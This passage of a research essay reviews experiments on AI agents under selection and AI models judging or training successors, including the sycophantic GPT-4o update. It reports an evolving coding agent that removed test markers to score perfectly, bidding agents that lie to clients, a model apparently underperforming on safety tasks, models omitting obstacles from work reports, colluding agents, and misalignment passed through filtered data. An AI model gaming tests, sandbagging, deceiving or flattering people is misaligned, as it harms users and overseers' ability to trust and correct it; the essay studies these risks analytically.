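How much this loss matters depends on what one wants. In the model, the "right" behaviour is by definition whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, and rapid growth at everyone else's expense is what Hendrycks fears from natural selection. Selection on real outcomes would correct a designer's mistakes about which behaviours spread, but not about which are good.

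A designer can also learn about its successors' failures without facing a rival. If a successor designs bridges that collapse, the designer can find out by checking the bridges as well as the test scores. It could also keep some older lineages running regardless of their scores, and compare their practical results with those of the successors it currently favours. Lo and Zhao recommend that human developers do something similar, by having independent evaluators assess actual outcomes and by keeping the power to reject a change. Their model holds the evaluator's target fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a designer might use such comparisons to correct its own test.

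## Experiments on populations of AI agents under selection

A mathematical model needs an assumption about how successors differ from their parents. In an experiment with language models, the models themselves produce the variation, so the results can include side effects that nobody built in.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 AI agents that met all three of Lewontin's conditions. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agents differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 agents answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

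Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the *accuracy condition*, a wrong answer also cost them 500 units. In the *token condition*, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program running the experiment deleted it. The program then randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its prompt "with variation" to make a replacement.

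There was no money in the *neutral condition*. Each round, the program deleted two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also picked at random. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
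| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy fell by almost three quarters in the token condition, although no rule rewarded wrong answers.

Selection was strong in both markets. An agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units per round in the accuracy condition and went bankrupt after about five rounds. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units per round in the token condition. To break even, agents needed 80% accuracy in the accuracy condition or answers of at most 100 tokens in the token condition. The average agent in the token condition still wrote 160 tokens at the end, so its accuracy might have fallen further in a longer run.

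The evolved prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read what changed. Late prompts from the accuracy condition include "Double-check your calculations", while the token condition produced "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

The agents never traded or communicated with one another, although the researchers describe these populations as markets. One program deleted and copied agents according to fixed rules, so the experiment is closer to selection by a single designer than to a real economy.

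### Selection without scheming

Agents in the token condition gave short, wrong answers because the program had deleted the ones that wrote more. The agents could not have been scheming, because nobody told them how payment worked or that they could go bankrupt, and they got no feedback on their answers and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either.

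This supports the view of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that selection can produce unwanted behaviour in systems with no motive for it. It is weaker evidence against Boudry's claim that a drive for self-preservation would be slow to evolve, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 could already answer briefly or at length, and the evolving prompts only changed which it did. Twenty-five rounds of selection were enough to favour some of the model's existing behaviours over others, but the experiment did not test whether selection on prompts can create new ones.

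### Correlated traits

Biologists call traits *correlated* if they tend to change together under selection because they share an underlying cause. Here the cause is that language models do better at hard arithmetic when they write out the intermediate steps, which uses tokens. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create the link.

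If token use and accuracy are linearly related and agents inherit both traits fully, a shift of one standard deviation in token use brings a shift of about 0.82 standard deviations in accuracy, whether or not the selection criterion includes accuracy. A single designer therefore can't keep a trait steady by leaving it out of the criterion.

The researchers chose this example because they already knew about the link. Other links are harder to foresee. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in many unrelated situations. A designer could look for such links by letting a population vary without selection, measuring as many traits as possible, and checking which ones change together. It could also penalize several traits at once, as the researchers suggest for a follow-up.

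Selection in the token condition also reduced the population's variety. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from the same founder, out of an original 20. This did not happen in any neutral run, where an average of 6.7 founding lineages survived. A designer that later regretted its choice would have few other lineages to return to unless it had kept copies.

### What copying does by itself

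The neutral condition separates selection from transmission bias. Deletion and copying are random, so any consistent change in the population must come from the rewriting. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because a model asked to vary a prompt tends to make it more elaborate. But the ten runs differed so much that the rise was not statistically significant, and it may have been due to chance.

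This uncertainty affects the two markets differently. In the token condition, the possible bias would have worked against selection, but selection clearly outweighed it, since accuracy ended at 10% instead of 67%. In the accuracy condition, the bias and selection would have acted in the same direction. Accuracy ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but token use did not, so the researchers do not attribute the increase in tokens to selection. Any bias also had fewer chances to act in the accuracy condition, where the program replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the neutral condition.

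An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had no such control. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, AI agents played a game about giving to others for ten generations, and the top half survived each time. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. These differences might reflect selection or how each model rewrites a strategy when passing it on.

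Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, which introduces its own biases. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, retrained small neural networks on their own output for several generations without selection. An image generator that began with thirty kinds of image was producing only one within fifteen generations. When real images made up about 10% of its training data, it kept all thirty. Networks that generate sequences had the opposite bias, giving some probability to items they had never seen.

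In Gilestro's simplest model, the diversity a lineage keeps depends on the number of real examples added per generation, *m*, not their share of the training data. As long as real examples are a small minority, the lineage keeps about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of its original diversity. Ten real examples per generation are enough to keep 95%, whether the rest of the training set contains hundreds of items or millions.

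Protecting one particular rare trait is much harder. If the trait appears in one of every 10,000 real examples, adding 10,000 real examples per generation gives only a 63% chance of including it. A designer that trained each successor on its predecessor's work could lose a rarely used safeguard this way, even though no test had selected against it.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In the market experiment, a separate call to a language model wrote each new prompt. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry discussed as an example of breeding, the agents write their own successors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) started with a single coding agent that could edit its own code, including its tools and its way of working through a task, but not the weights of the language model it ran on.

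Each run had 80 steps. In each step, a program chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent studied its own test records, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of itself. The program tested the copy on coding problems and added it to the archive, unless the copy could no longer edit code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its score and fell with the number of offspring it had, but never reached zero. The agents could not change any of these rules.

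The best agents improved from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Two comparison runs did worse:

- When the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon tapered off.
- When each agent built only on the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents. A designer that kept only the top scorer in each round would probably have deleted them, and so lost their descendants, including the best agent. This fits Harris's argument that a program's long-run success depends more on its descendants than on its own score.

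Most of the gains seem real, not quirks of the test. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they had not used during the run, the best agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the starting agent scored 19%.

#### A lineage that satisfied the score

The agent described earlier, which earned a perfect score by removing the test's markers, came from a smaller experiment on made-up tool use. One lineage reached 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements, while the cheating lineage reached 2 after only two modifications.

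The program could not tell these apart. An agent's chance of becoming a parent was roughly proportional to its score, so the agent that had cheated was about a fifth more likely to be picked than the honest one, other things being equal. Hiding the checking code from the agents made such cheating less frequent, but neither that nor an explicit instruction to leave the relevant markers alone prevented it.

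People caught the cheating afterwards. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the archive records every change in a lineage, which made the cheating easy to trace. A unified designer could keep the same records, but it would also have to read them and care whether a high score meant the problem had been solved.

Improving alignment tests as a population evolves may help prevent selection for deception. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) modelled populations selected by such tests, which are meant to check whether a model has the values its makers want. Most of the simulated populations ended up with deceptive models that scored well but had little true value. Only making the evaluators more capable while also adapting the tests over time significantly improved scores, honesty and true value together.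 These results depend on the programmers' assumptions about deception, so they are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real agents.

### Training for an audience

Selection can also act on what a model writes, without any model being copied or deleted. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write two versions of each sales pitch, election message and social media post. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. In the variant of the method shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

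Another model, GPT-4o, then checked how often the messages contained several kinds of harmful content:

| Kind of content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
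| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter in the same experiment, so the direction of the change depends on the model as well as the incentive.

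The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check them against the facts. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou also showed real people product descriptions from Llama before and after training. The people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

The figures only partly fit the explanation that the models became dishonest because dishonesty wins. With a simpler training method, Qwen's win rate in sales rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while its misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches. Some of the rise in misrepresentation may have come along with other features of the winning messages, as accuracy did with token use.

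### Learning within one agent

Several papers use "evolution" to mean that agents change through experience, which is different from selection between agents. In the market experiment, the population changed only because the program deleted some agents and copied others, while each agent stayed the same. An agent that revises its own instructions can change even if nobody copies or deletes agents, so control over reproduction would not prevent such changes.

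*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied learning of this kind in agents that competed for contracts. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities and costs. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based only on the agents' public statements. Another copy of GPT-4o compared those statements with the private profiles. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its instructions once.

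Six models tried this in 50 scenarios. When their instructions did not mention deception, they told the client at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before they had rewritten anything, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. Win rates rose far more, with GPT-5's going from 6% to 48%. The agents were therefore already deceptive before they evolved, and a single revision made their bids much more successful and somewhat more deceptive.

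The paper calls deception an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which in biology means one that rare alternatives cannot displace once most of a population has adopted it. One rewrite by one agent can't establish that deception is stable in this sense. When the researchers tried guiding the agents towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But by the paper's count, its bids contained more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided reflection, though they appeared in a smaller share of its turns. It is therefore unclear whether an honest agent would have won.

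Evolved agents were exploiting loopholes in the tests that scored them long before language models existed. Ying and colleagues cite examples from a 2020 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution by Joel Lehman and colleagues.

#### When experience undoes training

AI models can lose good habits through learning, even without competition. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) let models choose between solving a mathematics problem directly and using a coding tool, which cost more but helped with hard problems. The models kept a history of their choices and rewards, and their weights did not change.

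The researchers trained one model to use the tool when appropriate, and it initially did so on 57% of hard problems. After five rounds of experience with easy problems, it used the tool on 17% of hard problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%. Accuracy fell less, from 55% to 50%, in a version without this extra training, so the early advantage from the training was lost with experience.

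The same paper has an experiment in which habits spread between agents. Eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. All eight then saw what the others had done and how it had turned out.

Collusion tended to spread over the three rounds when success required two or four colluders, but it declined and often almost disappeared when success required six or eight. Colluding benefits an agent on average if it succeeds more than half the time, and a higher threshold makes success much less likely. One group of trained agents with a threshold of four began by colluding 35.7% of the time. If each agent colludes with that probability, a colluding agent succeeds about 48% of the time, so a little early luck can lead the whole group to collude. With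 a threshold of six, it would succeed only 6% of the time.

No agent in this experiment left descendants, but a behaviour spread because agents saw it succeed. This looks much like selection among behaviours rather than agents, with behaviours passed on through the shared history. A unified designer that tracked only which systems it had copied would miss this spread. Isolating its systems or regularly resetting them would help here too.

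*Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that agents can change in unintended and sometimes harmful ways when they update their underlying model, memory, tools or workflow, even if they run on leading models.

### The missing AI breeder

People wrote the rules in all these experiments, and the rules had large effects. Agents that began with nearly identical prompts ended up at 94% or 10% accuracy depending on what the rules rewarded, and a higher threshold stopped collusion from spreading. This is good evidence that a central rule-setter can steer a population, although the populations were small and the runs were short.

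The rules also stayed fixed while the populations changed. A unified designer that saw accuracy fall from 37% to 10% could start penalizing wrong answers in the next round. But it would have to be measuring accuracy already, and if a different trait were getting worse, it might not be measuring that one.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to making an AI the breeder. It extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents could also rewrite the procedure they used to produce new agents. Some agents added a lasting memory and a record of past performance. Procedures that evolved on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, also produced better agents for grading olympiad-level mathematics. But in the main experiments, people fixed the tests and the rule for choosing parents. The paper reports only preliminary results from letting the system improve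 how it chooses parents.

No published experiment appears to have let a capable AI set the selection criterion and choose the parents over many generations. Such an experiment would need a separate measure of the successors' quality that the AI never saw. Otherwise, researchers would have to use the AI's own scores to judge whether its breeding had worked.

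## Tests of AI models as judges and makers of other models

An AI breeder would have to tell good successors from bad ones and avoid passing on anything unintended when it builds them. Researchers can test these two abilities separately on current models, without running a full breeding experiment.

### Choosing between research proposals

A designer would do much of its judging before any successor exists, when it decides which ideas for improving its systems are worth testing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research, where nobody can look up the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in reply to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test never covered. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question,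 then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers' initial preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would make the same choice on these pairs 77% of the time.

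Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 AI models tested, matching the experts' choice 60% of the time. The others scored between about 41% and the high fifties, a range that guessing could produce.

How much would a 60% judge help a designer that picks the best of 100 candidates? If scores and real worth both follow a bell curve, a judge that ranks a random pair correctly with probability *p* produces scores whose correlation with worth is sin(π(*p* − ½)). Multiplying this by 2.51, the expected top value among 100 draws, gives the winner's expected worth in standard deviations above the average candidate:

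| Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with worth | Winner's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.5 |

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For Fable 5, that range runs from no progress to most of what the experts would achieve. The table also makes both look better than they are, because the test includes only pairs that one expert found clearly different.

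#### Where the models went wrong

Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. A designer could deal with this by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers, as Baig and colleagues did.

The other main error is harder to remove by averaging. The instructions asked judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, and the models saw the same instructions. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on that question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different ones. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

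Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but these pairs most resemble a designer's tournament, in which every candidate answers the same brief. A judge with this bias would favour successors that follow the brief closely over those that do something more useful.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. No other model improved with more reasoning in both of the formats that Baig and colleagues tried. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web.

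It is also unclear how closely a designer should want to agree with these experts. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 21% of the disagreements to researchers weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. They attributed another 23% to different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 17% to someone misreading the proposal. An AI designer would have its own priorities, so part of the gap between 60% and 77% may reflect different values instead of poor judgement. The scores do not show how much, and the designer would still have to be right about the facts.

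### Judging when results come back

Models do much better when an experiment can prove them wrong. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, and also mentions criticism of the test and a possible leak of its contents.

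Feedback is one likely reason models do better here than on TASTE. When an experiment gives a disappointing result, the model can use that result to choose its next experiment. A judge of safety proposals gets no such correction. If this pattern holds for a unified designer, its lineage would improve fastest in traits the designer can measure quickly, and much more slowly in traits such as trustworthiness.

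Ordinary office work falls in between, because a person can check it but no program can score it reliably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. They tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A designer that selected models by this index would have treated them as roughly equal.

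AI judges that inspect the work directly are not yet a full substitute for people either. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI agent that judges finished work for a benchmark of remote work. The agent opens the work in real applications, as a client would, and decides whether to accept it, but the researchers concluded that they still needed human judges. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D. It delivered a crude, untextured model along with an attractive picture made with an image generator, so a judge who looked only at the picture would have overrated the work.

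Judges may also overrate small changes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise (quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model tended to overestimate how novel a minor variation on existing work was. A designer with this weakness might make near-copies of a design for many generations and record each one as an advance.

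### A preference for one's own work

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. Earlier studies had found the same tendency, which researchers call *self-preference*. TASTE could not have shown it, because an AI wrote all its proposals.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models judge summaries of news articles. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing. As the models got better at recognising their own writing, they preferred it more strongly.

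A model may not need to recognize its own writing to favor it, though. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka and colleagues found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text the model can easily predict, whether or not the model had written it. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so a preference for predictable text is enough to make it favor its own.

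A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, factual knowledge and programming questions with verifiable answers. Stronger models often favoured their own answers because those answers were correct. But models also often preferred their own answers when those answers were wrong. Stronger models were wrong less often, but showed this tendency more strongly when they were. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before judging reduced it.

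Anthropic found a similar benefit from reasoning when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Bloom, its tool for generating evaluations automatically. With more reasoning, the model showed less bias towards itself, mostly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. A consultant can reasonably decline in this way, but a unified designer has nobody else to make the decision.

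#### Selection for resemblance

Even a mild preference for the familiar adds up over repeated rounds. Take a population in which half the systems write in the designer's style and half do not, and in which the two halves are equally good. Each round, the designer compares random pairs and copies the one it prefers. When the styles differ, it picks the familiar one 60% of the time. If *x* is the share of systems with the familiar style, the share in the next round is:

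*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × 0.6 = *x* + 0.2*x*(1 − *x*)

The first round raises the share from 50% to 55%, and after ten rounds it is 89%. Resemblance to the judge has in effect become part of the selection criterion, although the designer never decided to select for its own style. Each of its choices would look reasonable by itself, because the two candidates were equally good.

A judge's bias towards its own style stops driving change once its successors match that style, whereas a test that overrates confidence can go on producing ever more confident systems. The bias could even help a designer that is trying to preserve its goals, because it favours successors that resemble the designer. But style is much easier to recognise than goals, and a successor could write exactly as the designer does and still have different goals.

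The limit also moves when the designer replaces itself. If the new designer differs slightly from the old one, it will prefer successors that resemble it. Nothing then pulls the lineage back towards the original, and a judge that compares candidates with itself cannot notice a change it has already undergone. Keeping the first version to judge later candidates would give the lineage a fixed reference point, although the old version might not understand much more capable successors.

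### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a designer with perfect judgement would have to build its candidates. One common method is *distillation*, in which a *student* model learns from a *teacher* model's output. If the designer is the teacher, it would presumably check that output for anything it didn't want to pass on.

Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that such checks can miss a trait completely. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only the answers that were short lists of whole numbers below 1,000. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these lists and asked it, in 50 wordings, to name its favourite animal. It named the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The results were similar for other animals and for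 trees. Copies trained on numbers from a model without such instructions showed no comparable change.

Harmful traits passed through in the same way. The researchers trained another teacher to write insecure computer code, and it became broadly hostile to people. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Its student still gave *misaligned* answers, such as recommending violence, to almost 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

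#### Why the shared starting point matters

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, apparently because both started training from the same initial weights. Students did not pick up the trait when they only read the numbers in a prompt, so the trait passes through training, not through a message that a model can decode.

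Cloud and colleagues proved that something like this has to happen under simple conditions. The argument, in outline, is as follows. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ, which makes it love owls. On any input *x*, the two models' outputs now differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the table of slopes that describes how the output responds to each weight. Training the student to match the teacher on *x* moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. How far this takes the student in the teacher's direction depends on the product:

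Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or does not move along Δ. This holds whatever the input is about, because no step of the argument depends on its content. If the models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for many other reasons and their slopes no longer match, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof covers only one small training step, but an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits suggests that the effect is much more general. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to imitate a few extra teacher outputs that did not represent digits. It could then classify more than half of real handwritten digits correctly, as long as it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

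#### Later work

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues studied how a teacher model passes on the trait. They traced most of the effect to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of the training removed most of the effect. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, were also usually enough to suppress it.

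This gives a designer some practical defences, but using a different base model may not be a complete defence. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues adapted the method to ordinary text and passed on attitudes, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, between models from different families. The mechanism may be different, because ordinary text, unlike a list of numbers, can carry faint hints of an attitude in its wording.

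A unified designer would normally share a starting point with its successors. This is exactly true of a designer made of many copies of one model that trains further copies on its own output. Its successors would then resemble it in ways that no inspection of the training data would reveal, and heredity requires only that offspring resemble their parents. If some copies of the designer have drifted and produce more of the training data than others, selection can act on differences that the designer doesn't know exist.

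The designer would have a better chance of finding inherited traits by testing the successors themselves. It could train one student on its own output and another on output from an older, unchanged version, and compare their behavior. But it would have to ask the right questions. Cloud and colleagues found the love of owls because they had put it in the teacher model and knew to ask about animals.

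### Repairing failures that have a test

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026). AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers and, like a designer, looked for ways to make other models behave as intended. They reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

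The restriction to "well-characterized" failures is important because someone had already noticed each failure, described it and built a test to measure it. The agents could therefore try a method, check whether the score fell and keep what worked, much as in *TasteVal*. The same agents could probably remove a love of owls if someone gave them a test for it, but without one they would have no reason to look for it.

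The restriction leaves out failures that nobody has described, failures too rare to show up in a test of reasonable length, and cases in which the test is wrong. If a fix for one failure makes an unmeasured trait worse, as rewarding short answers made arithmetic worse in the market experiment, the fix will still count as a success.

The maker's attitude to a task can also affect the result. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, cites an OpenAI test that gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities work. The model met about 10% of the hidden requirements under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence of a strategy and suggested a simpler explanation, that the model treats safety tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing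 them openly. If so, a model with no plan for its successors could still leave them less safe by putting less effort into safety research than into other work.

### Testing a model that trains its successor

AI models already help train other models. Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, describes GPT-6 Astra as the first OpenAI release whose training was supervised by earlier OpenAI models. It is therefore useful to know whether models pass on their own preferences to the successors they train.

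System cards provide some of the relevant evidence. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework compares this level to giving every researcher at the company a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The rating measures how much a model can help build other models, and a model could help a great deal without passing on anything unwanted.

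Other tests measure how models behave while they work. The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A designer that relied on such reports from its subordinate systems would judge its new successors too favourably. OpenAI also cautions, in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

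A direct test could combine these methods with those of Cloud and colleagues. Researchers would give two copies of one model opposite preferences on a minor matter. Each copy would then train a successor from the same written specification, base model and budget. If the successors differed on that matter across many repetitions, the makers must have passed on their preferences through the examples they wrote, the candidates they favoured or the effort they put in. Repeating the experiment with an independent judge choosing the candidates would show how much of the difference came from self-preference. Repeating it with a different base model for the successors would show how much depended on makers and successors sharing a starting point.

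## How developers choose which models are kept and copied today

People currently make the choices a unified designer would make about which models to keep and copy. Each AI developer makes them alone for its own *closed* models, whose weights it keeps secret. Customers can use these models through the developer's servers but cannot copy them, so the developer already has nearly complete control over their copying. The models that developers have released, withdrawn and retired therefore provide some evidence of what such control prevents.

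### From training run to retirement

After an update went wrong, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them into one updated model. Much of the selection during training is among answers, not models. In *reinforcement learning*, the model answers a prompt, several *reward signals* rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the engineers decide how much each one counts.

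A run also produces *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Together with later decisions, this gives at least six points at which a developer chooses:

| Stage | What the choice is between | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a training run | Training data, reward signals and their weights | Researchers and engineers |
| Reinforcement learning | Possible answers to a prompt | Automatic scoring, partly based on users' ratings |
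| Checkpoints and candidates | Versions of the model | Staff, largely by test scores |
| Comparison test | A few finalists | Staff, guided by how a small group of users reacts |
| Release | Launching or holding back | Managers, advised by expert testers |
| Retirement | Models still in service | Managers, who look at usage and cost |

A model that pleases people has an advantage at three of the six stages, even though no model in the table can copy itself. Users' reactions affect reinforcement learning, the comparison test and the decision to retire a model.

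### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed that April's update from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They tested these on some users, who preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered people too much. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on April 25.

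Users complained at once. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later said that the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday, two days after the release, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

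OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Models trained on the preferences of a simulated audience in the experiments had a similar problem, but OpenAI's ratings came from real users.

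The comparison test could not detect this fault because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether users liked the answers. A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The expert testers provided such a check, but managers overruled them. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some felt the behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

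Withdrawing HH did not remove the flattery. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged had also been too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lacked its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Flattery survived because the same model had useful abilities, much as a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a successful one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, though such reports cannot show how much any one version contributed.

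OpenAI then promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if users in a comparison test liked the model. In June 2025 it withdrew another update, to its o4-mini model, in less than a week. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. So a developer can sometimes catch a side effect without waiting for public complaints, if its monitoring covers that effect.

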